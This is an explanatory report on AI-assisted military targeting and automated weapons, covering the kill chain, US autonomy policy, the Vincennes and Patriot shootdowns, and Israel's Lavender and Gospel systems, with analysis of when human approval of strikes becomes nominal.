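# Automated command and control of weapons and the risk of delegating too many lethal decisions to machines

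## What command and control is, and what it means to delegate a lethal decision

Command and control is the work of running a military force, which means learning what is happening, deciding what to do, and directing ships, aircraft and soldiers to do it. Computers have done some of this work for decades, but their share has grown quickly in the past few years. AI systems now search video and intercepted signals for targets, rank the targets they find, and match them with weapons. Some drones can complete an attack without a pilot. Armed forces that use such systems generally tell critics that a person remains in charge. Whether that person can still change anything depends on details such as how many minutes they have for each target and what happens if they refuse one.

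The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) gives the Pentagon's formal definition of command and control as the exercise of "authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces. Less formally, it is how the department makes operational decisions. In Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, command is the lawful authority an officer holds over subordinates, while control is the communication that carries the officer's decisions and intent to them. Software can take over a great deal of control, since much of it consists of moving information and orders, but a computer cannot hold command, because command is a legal relation between people.

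### One air strike, step by step

American officers divide an attack into six steps, which they call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that American forces would soon be able to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" were added later.

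The chain could move quickly long before current AI systems existed. *It's About Time* (Benitez 2017) gives the times for a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a residential neighbourhood. At 2:48 commanders diverted a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. American soldiers captured Hussein alive that December.

The fullest public account of what people do at each step is the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 reissue. The new edition adds requirements on reducing civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). Suppose an enemy has been firing rockets from trucks in a valley, and a surveillance drone passes overhead.

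Finding means noticing something that might be a target. Commanders decide in advance what matters and where to look, and analysts watch what the sensors send back. Image-recognition software can now do much of the watching and mark every vehicle that resembles a launcher. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, takes in more than 179 data feeds by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's count (GZERO Media, *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026), which is more than any staff could read unaided.

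Fixing the truck means identifying it and locating it precisely enough to hit it. Someone turns another sensor on it, perhaps by pulling an aircraft off a different job, and estimates how long the truck will stay exposed. Software can combine the video with other data, such as a radio signal from the same spot, and suggest a label to the analyst. Tracking means keeping sensors on the truck as it moves. If it disappears behind a warehouse and a truck comes out the other side, the staff may have to fix it again or start over. Tracking programs follow an object from frame to frame, and analysts can also play the recording backwards to see which depot the truck came from.

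The "target" step involves most of the human judgement and can take longer than any other. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire. They estimate who else the explosion would hurt, choose a weapon, and get approval from someone with the authority to give it. A commander can delegate that authority to a staff officer or an aircrew, but for some sensitive targets it stays with someone above the commander of the whole operation. Software can suggest which unit is best placed to attack, and developers want it to do more. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

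To engage the truck, a person confirms that it is hostile and orders the attack, and the weapon's operator has to receive and understand the order. With Maven, once a person approves, the software now sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A missile with terminal guidance can also steer itself through the last part of its flight.

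Finally, sensors observe the spot again, and staff assess whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of a Georgetown University research centre, expect language models to speed up these damage reports. But Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that when the data systems that produced the target also supply the evidence about the result, staff infer success without observing it and can miss a mistake made at the first step.

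In practice the steps overlap, and an armed drone that spots the truck itself can carry out several almost at once. Who starts each action may also be changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of its joint targeting doctrine. Bloomberg obtained the revision, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarised it. Under the existing rules a person starts each action. Under the revision, AI would start some of them, with a person supervising. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

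### Why armed forces automate

Militaries automate targeting work partly because sensors produce large volumes of data and there are too few staff to analyse it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 people did targeting work comparable to what the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did in 2022 with 20 people and Maven, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. This comparison measures the labour saved, not how many of the targets were correct.

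Planned air strikes still run on a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War, because planners must match every target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and a tanker. One researcher watched General Tommy Franks, who led the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had become urgent. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI could turn work of hours or days "into seconds". In the same post he promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true only if the final human decision does not itself take hours or days.

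When dozens of missiles approach a ship together, a crew that approves each interception separately may run out of time. Radio links also fail. The U.S. Air Force expects opponents to be able to disrupt its communications, and tells its people to prepare to make decisions without contact with headquarters. The problem is worse for a remotely piloted drone, because jamming cuts off the pilot. Software on board can finish the attack, but without the link, nobody can call it off.

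### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system, such as Maven, gathers information, ranks it or makes recommendations, and leaves the order to attack to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no single agreed definition in the literature, so they describe such systems by what they do: take in data of all kinds, generate insights from it, let users build their own displays, automate steps that carry out a decision, share information, and connect directly to other military systems.

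The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. So a missile fired at one chosen tank is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself all the way, whereas a drone sent to destroy any tanks of a certain model that it encounters is autonomous. The Congressional Research Service notes that the distinction depends on the operator's role and has little to do with how advanced the technology is.

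The directive does not cover decision-support software, because the department excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that nominates a thousand buildings for attack therefore does not need the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons, although a single drone might need it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that it is also unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would belong.

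Most public debate uses a different vocabulary, which describes where the person stands:

- In the loop: a person must approve each attack. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly fit here, and so does an officer approving targets from a decision-support system.
- On the loop: the machine attacks unless a person stops it. American air-defence systems have had automatic modes of this sort since the 1980s.
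- Out of the loop: once someone has activated the system, nobody has a further part in the attack.

The US definition of an autonomous weapon covers both of the last two positions. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although it is often said to. The Pentagon's directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that judgment can be made well before the attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The paper predates the directive's 2023 revision, but the revision added no such requirement. Even Annett and Giordano, who work at the Pentagon's own National Defense University, mistakenly write that the directive mandates human involvement in every engagement.

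A deeper problem with the labels is that they record whether a person acts but not what the person knows. Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles and identifies 40 as launchers, and an officer reviews and approves each one. The officer is in the loop by any definition, but never saw the other 9,960 vehicles, and so cannot notice if the software has labelled every water tanker in the valley as a launcher while ignoring identical tankers elsewhere. Annett and Giordano describe this as ranking, framing and narrowing, in which the software determines much of what the person decides about, even though the person keeps the authority to decide.

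In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a lieutenant colonel who works with AI, similarly warns that operators risk coming to validate the model's logic instead of challenging it independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make this worse. Speed would too. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that concern from a hearing in Washington in September.

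An approval can also become outdated before the weapons reach their target. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is then unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. A person selected the formation, but it no longer exists, and it is uncertain whether the drones would still be carrying out that person's decision or making new ones.

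### What the law asks of the attacker

Three duties under the law of war matter here. Their best-known statement is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians are off limits unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: even against a military target, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
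- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to limit harm to civilians. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that they were wrong.

None of these can be reduced to a software score. If software rates a building as 70 per cent likely to be a barracks, someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and governments have disagreed about what to presume when there is doubt. NATO targeting doctrine contains a presumption that, when there is doubt, a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected that wording in a reservation to an older edition, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows.

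"Feasible" is also ambiguous. An officer with ten seconds before a missile lands can feasibly check very little. It is much less clear that a headquarters may use lack of time as an excuse when it set the pace itself by buying software that produces targets faster than its staff can verify them.

### Over-delegation, with numbers

Over-delegation happens when the person formally responsible for an attack lacks the means to change what the machine proposes or does. That person needs time to examine that particular attack, independent evidence that did not come through the same software or records, and the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If any one of these is missing, the decision has been over-delegated.

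In a hypothetical case, a captain works a 12-hour shift approving targets, and the software proposes 240 of them, which leaves three minutes for each. A proper check, with fresh imagery from another source and a look at who lives nearby, takes 12 minutes, so the captain can check 60 targets and approves the other 180 unchecked. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, 12 of the 240 targets are wrong. If the captain picks the 60 at random and catches every error among them, the checks prevent about three bad strikes, and about nine go ahead.

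The brigade could pass the time test by putting four officers on the shift or by cutting the list to 60. Either change would give up some of the savings that made the software attractive, and more time alone may not help much. If eight of the 12 errors come from an old database that still lists a clinic as a barracks, and the officers can check targets only against that database, then four officers with 12 minutes per target will find the other four errors. They will approve the eight from the database, believing them to be valid targets, however much time they have.

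A human approves every attack in every version of this example. With independent imagery, the officers can identify all 12 mistaken targets. But if the brigade commander insists on 230 strikes a shift, they can refuse only ten, so they approve two strikes they know are mistaken.

Failing these tests is different from getting the target wrong. Officers with large staffs and careful procedures have made terrible mistakes without any AI recommending the target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A machine may well do better on average, and someone who believes that will fear delegation less. They would still need evidence of how often the machine is wrong where they plan to use it, and a person with the authority to switch it off if it is wrong too often.

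When a weapon acts alone, the tests have to apply to the earlier decision to switch it on or launch it. Nobody can review each shot of a system that intercepts missiles in seconds, or reach a drone that has lost its radio link. The tests are how long the person who made that decision had to consider the area and the people in it, what they knew beyond the manufacturer's assurances, and whether they were free to leave the weapon switched off.

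## Automated air defence: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Armed forces automated air defence decades before they automated the search for ground targets, because a missile can arrive before people have time to decide how to respond. The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot were the first large trials in combat. Both shot down aircraft that posed no threat. Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard in 1988, and Patriot shot down a British and an American jet in 2003. The Aegis crew had misread correct data from the computer, while the Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong.

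### How the systems classify an aircraft

Aegis and Patriot both start from a radar track, a numbered symbol whose position, course, speed and altitude the radar keeps updating. A track does not show the type of aircraft. Radar operators on the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

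Crews therefore also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship or battery sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode 3 codes, Mode 2 is military, and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct Mode 4 answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not answer either.

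On Vincennes, the crew did most of the classification of radar tracks. The regional command had ordered them to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The crew had also given Aegis rules for raising alerts automatically, but Flight 655 set off none of them. Patriot's software does more of the classification itself, comparing each track's flight path and IFF response with stored criteria. It then shows the crew a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals.

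The crew's next step depends on the mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the computer helps with the engagement, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few ways to influence the computer's choices before then. Ding, a political scientist, notes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Aegis could also automate everything from tracking to firing. But the crew of Vincennes fired its missiles manually.

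### The last seven minutes of Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired at its helicopter. The cruiser had pursued them, opened fire at 06:43 GMT and entered Iranian waters during the battle. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield.

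Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Vincennes detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away. The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline schedule, then noticed a Mode 2 code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. The airliner sent only a Mode 3 code throughout the flight. The sailor had selected its track, but the zone from which the equipment received IFF replies did not follow the track unless the operator moved it by hand. The zone stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and the inquiry concluded that the Mode 2 code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground.

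From then on most of the control room treated the track as a fighter. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. At 06:51 an officer reported an incoming F-14 to the regional commander, who agreed that Vincennes could fire if warnings failed. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The airliner's pilots answered none of the radio warnings, probably because they were too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency.

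Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. At about 15 miles a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and 38 seconds later the first of two missiles hit the airliner, which was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor. The inquiry compared the ship's data tapes with what various crew members remembered:

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member remembered |
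|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, then descending |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Some of these memories may come from after the impact. The inquiry traced one sailor's figure to 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling through 7,800 feet. But Rogers and his air-warfare adviser both testified that they had heard reports of a descent before the launch.

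Nobody has established why the petty officer made those reports when the display showed the aircraft climbing steadily. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who had accepted that the aircraft was an attacking F-14 unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. The inquiry also thought the petty officer might have read out the falling range and others might have mistaken it for altitude.

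Ding puts more weight on the design. The consoles showed altitude only as a number, so an operator had to compare readings over time to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued without success in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this directly. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show current altitude.

Another theory, which Ding takes from Captain Kristen Dotterway, is that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number had changed. Aegis automatically changed the track's number from 4474 to 4131 after a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft. The number 4474 then went to an American plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received a report of that plane's descent. The inquiry concluded that no such mix-up had occurred, although its timeline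 records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the US commander for the region, wrote that the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had determined the decision, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship and ignoring warnings.

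Fogarty also found that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information. That makes Vincennes a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. The air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Launching the missiles required Rogers to turn the key, an officer to select the missile and a supervisor to authorise the firing. All three believed the target was an F-14, so the extra steps added no independent check. Aboard the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, two crew members had judged the aircraft to be an Iranian pilgrimage flight, but the ship's tactical officer did not recall hearing this.

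Rogers had the authority to hold fire and used it once, but he had little time to decide. He learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention.

### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misclassification is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

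In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left operators too little time to manage each interception. The Army came home very confident in Patriot, even though a software timing error had let a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, killing 28 soldiers. According to Hawley, the Army later cut crews' training and used less experienced operators. Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. In 2004, a technical specialist who had investigated the friendly-fire incidents told Hawley that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

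### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), these criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

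The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The board of inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

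Commanders now wanted a second look before each launch, so they had batteries stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired on the battery, believing it to be an enemy system. Nobody died. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. By Hawley's account, its seeker had found the aircraft while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

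An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had the authority to withhold fire, but either did not know or did not remember that the order would launch the interceptor.

### How often Patriot was wrong

In an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, against friendly aircraft. Ding puts the friendly share at 25 per cent, or three incidents in 12 engagements, by including the F-16, although Patriot did not fire on it.

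The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, of which Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but the 18 per cent is more useful to a crew with a target on the screen. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, software that rarely misidentifies an aircraft can still be wrong about a large share of the targets it reports.

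The risks were already known. The board noted that Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

### Hawley on supervising an automated weapon

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence chief, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the Army study that followed and came to think that crews mostly cannot. People are bad at watching a system that almost always works. When something goes wrong, they need time to understand the situation before they can intervene. They also need more expertise than an operator who controls the weapon directly, because they are left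 to handle the unusual cases.

Hawley's team found automation bias in the crews, which later experiments have tried to measure. But the team put much of the blame on the designers, who had automated every function they could and left people to monitor the result. The rules required "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience officials treated "a warm body" at the console as enough. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much better, because the identification failures left them so little time and information to overrule the computer.

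### The case for automatic modes, and the remedies

Hawley still supports automatic modes against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve each interception. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board rated eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. The board objected that the Army had used procedures suited to heavy missile attacks in a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

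After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

Later remedies were more precise. The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement without putting the launchers on standby. It also taught crews to question the computer's classifications. British commanders recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Crowe had recommended that the large Aegis screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

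Training proved harder to change. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built around difficult cases, but the Army bought more training equipment and left its teaching methods largely unchanged. It also kept moving operators to new posts before they became proficient. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in Patriot tests when events did not follow the script.

Crews defending against drones can also have too little time to decide whether to fire. An attack drone flying at 100 knots takes six minutes to cover ten nautical miles, which is far longer than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide. But if 30 drones arrive together, a crew has only 12 seconds for each. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons keeps the arrangement used for Patriot, exempting automatic systems from senior review if they defend a base or ship against sudden or massed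 attacks and an operator supervises them. It also exempts systems that only jam drones. A mistake with a jammer is usually less deadly than a mistake with a missile.

Air defence crews can still shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot crews did in 2003. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had been defending against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting. Both aviators ejected and survived.

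## Lavender and the Gospel: target lists made by software in Gaza

The Israeli intelligence officers who picked out houses to bomb in Gaza had more time than air defence crews facing incoming missiles, yet one of them describes checks that took 20 seconds. The bombing began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted about 240. Israeli intelligence used two decision-support systems to find targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas, which governed Gaza, or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Even Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, agrees that Lavender is not one, because a human separately decides whether to strike.

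Much of what the public knows about both systems comes from +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The sources for both articles were anonymous, and the Israeli military denies central parts of what they said.

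According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, some of Abraham's military sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified. But outsiders cannot check an anonymous officer's account against the software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

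### From surveillance data to an air strike

The Gospel combines large amounts of intelligence and recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that intelligence staff had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the army's new AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day. One person who worked there told +972 Magazine that they followed a checklist, had no time to investigate a target in depth, and felt judged by how many targets they generated.

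By 10 November 2023 the military had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it attacked at most 6,231 in 51 days, or about 120 a day. These totals cover all targets, regardless of how the military found them.

Lavender starts with data from Israel's surveillance of Gaza, such as phone locations, intercepted communications, camera footage, payments and family ties. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the software data on a few confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The software then scores each unlabelled person from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble the known militants.

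Civilians can resemble militants for innocent reasons. Abraham heard that Lavender had wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggested clues that such a system could use, including changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians displaced by war also do these things.

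Officers then set a threshold score, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. After this check, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score.

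For suspected junior militants, the remaining check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice. This check catches cases where a militant's wife now has his phone, but misses those where he has given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

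Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. The army preferred to bomb them there because homes were easier to find. In one case, an officer understood that a man was home at 8 p.m., but the bombs didn't fall until 3 a.m. By then the man had moved his family elsewhere, but two other families with children were in the building.

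Before a strike, officers also needed an estimate of how many civilians would die. Abraham describes software that took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five, even if all ten were still there or displaced relatives had moved in. After strikes on junior militants, the sources said, the army stopped checking who had died, so it could not use those strikes to learn how often the lists and estimates were wrong.

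### How the threshold changes the list

B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold. "They really shouted at us," he said of the pressure to find more targets. When the army used a broader definition, the software started marking civil defence workers and police officers.

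Nobody has published how accuracy varied with the score. The invented figures below show why this matters, assuming that people with lower scores are less likely to be militants:

| Lowest score on the list | People on the list | People wrongly marked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 8,800 | 24% |

If officers had taken their sample with the threshold at 80, they would have found the software 90 per cent accurate. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 17,000 people, of whom 6,800, or 40 per cent, are not militants. An officer who relied on the old sample would badly underestimate the risk that a newly added person is not a militant.

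### What follows from the reported figures

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Checking each name for twenty seconds would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in two 12-hour shifts each. The 37,000 were potential targets and the army did not bomb them all, so neither figure is a count of strikes.

Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so the 3,700 errors would be only about one in 600 of the Gazans who were not militants. As with Patriot in 2003, the error rate can be tiny across everyone the software examines but much larger among the targets it reports.

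The true error rate was probably higher than 10 per cent when the list was longest, at 37,000 people. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90 per cent of the list was correct, it contained 33,300 real militants. At least 3,300 of them would have to belong to Islamic Jihad, and Lavender would have to have missed almost nobody in Hamas. It is more likely that the list included many people who worked for the Hamas government or merely knew someone in the group.

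It is also unclear what the sample measured. Abraham sometimes describes it as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and sometimes as accuracy about membership of its military wing. The distinction matters legally because a civil servant in a Hamas ministry is normally a civilian. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of Hamas operatives used in training included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

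Some people find Lavender's 90 per cent accuracy reassuring. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, a blog post, suggests that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan misidentified militants considerably more often. This is the blogger's impression, not a measurement, but it could be right. B. also trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But a lower error rate can still produce many more errors if the list grows. Officers who get 30 per cent of 50 targets wrong make 15 mistakes, while a 10 per cent error rate on Lavender's list of 37,000 produces 3,700.

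### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. Their statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. The military said it used no AI that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one, and denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

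The IDF (2024) gave a longer description in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. By this account, the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might investigate. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A different person, the operational commander, then decides whether to attack. The rules require an assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and forbid identifying a target solely from either tool. The IDF argues that the tools reduce mistakes by showing analysts more of the relevant intelligence.

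Parts of the two accounts are compatible, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. B.'s 20 seconds also covered only one stage, and he said a strike still depended on an examination of the expected civilian deaths. An intelligence officer may not have seen everything the commander considered afterwards. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026), an opinion article about a later film, questions whether the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

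Other parts are hard to reconcile. Two officers recalled fixed limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, with no weighing of the individual case, while the IDF says it never makes these assessments by category. The IDF also denies using AI to identify militants, which conflicts with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. In footage and slides Abraham obtained, he described software that learned from lists of known militants and found others who resembled them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, although he stressed that people make the final decisions. Abraham does not quote him naming Lavender, so the lecture may have concerned a different program, but the IDF's denial covered all its AI systems. The lecture is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview because the speaker was a serving commander describing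 his own unit's work.

The Washington Post also interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. In its report, which the NZ Herald carried, the researcher Steven Feldstein said that the IDF appeared to have loosened its limits on civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

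### What emerged in 2025 and 2026

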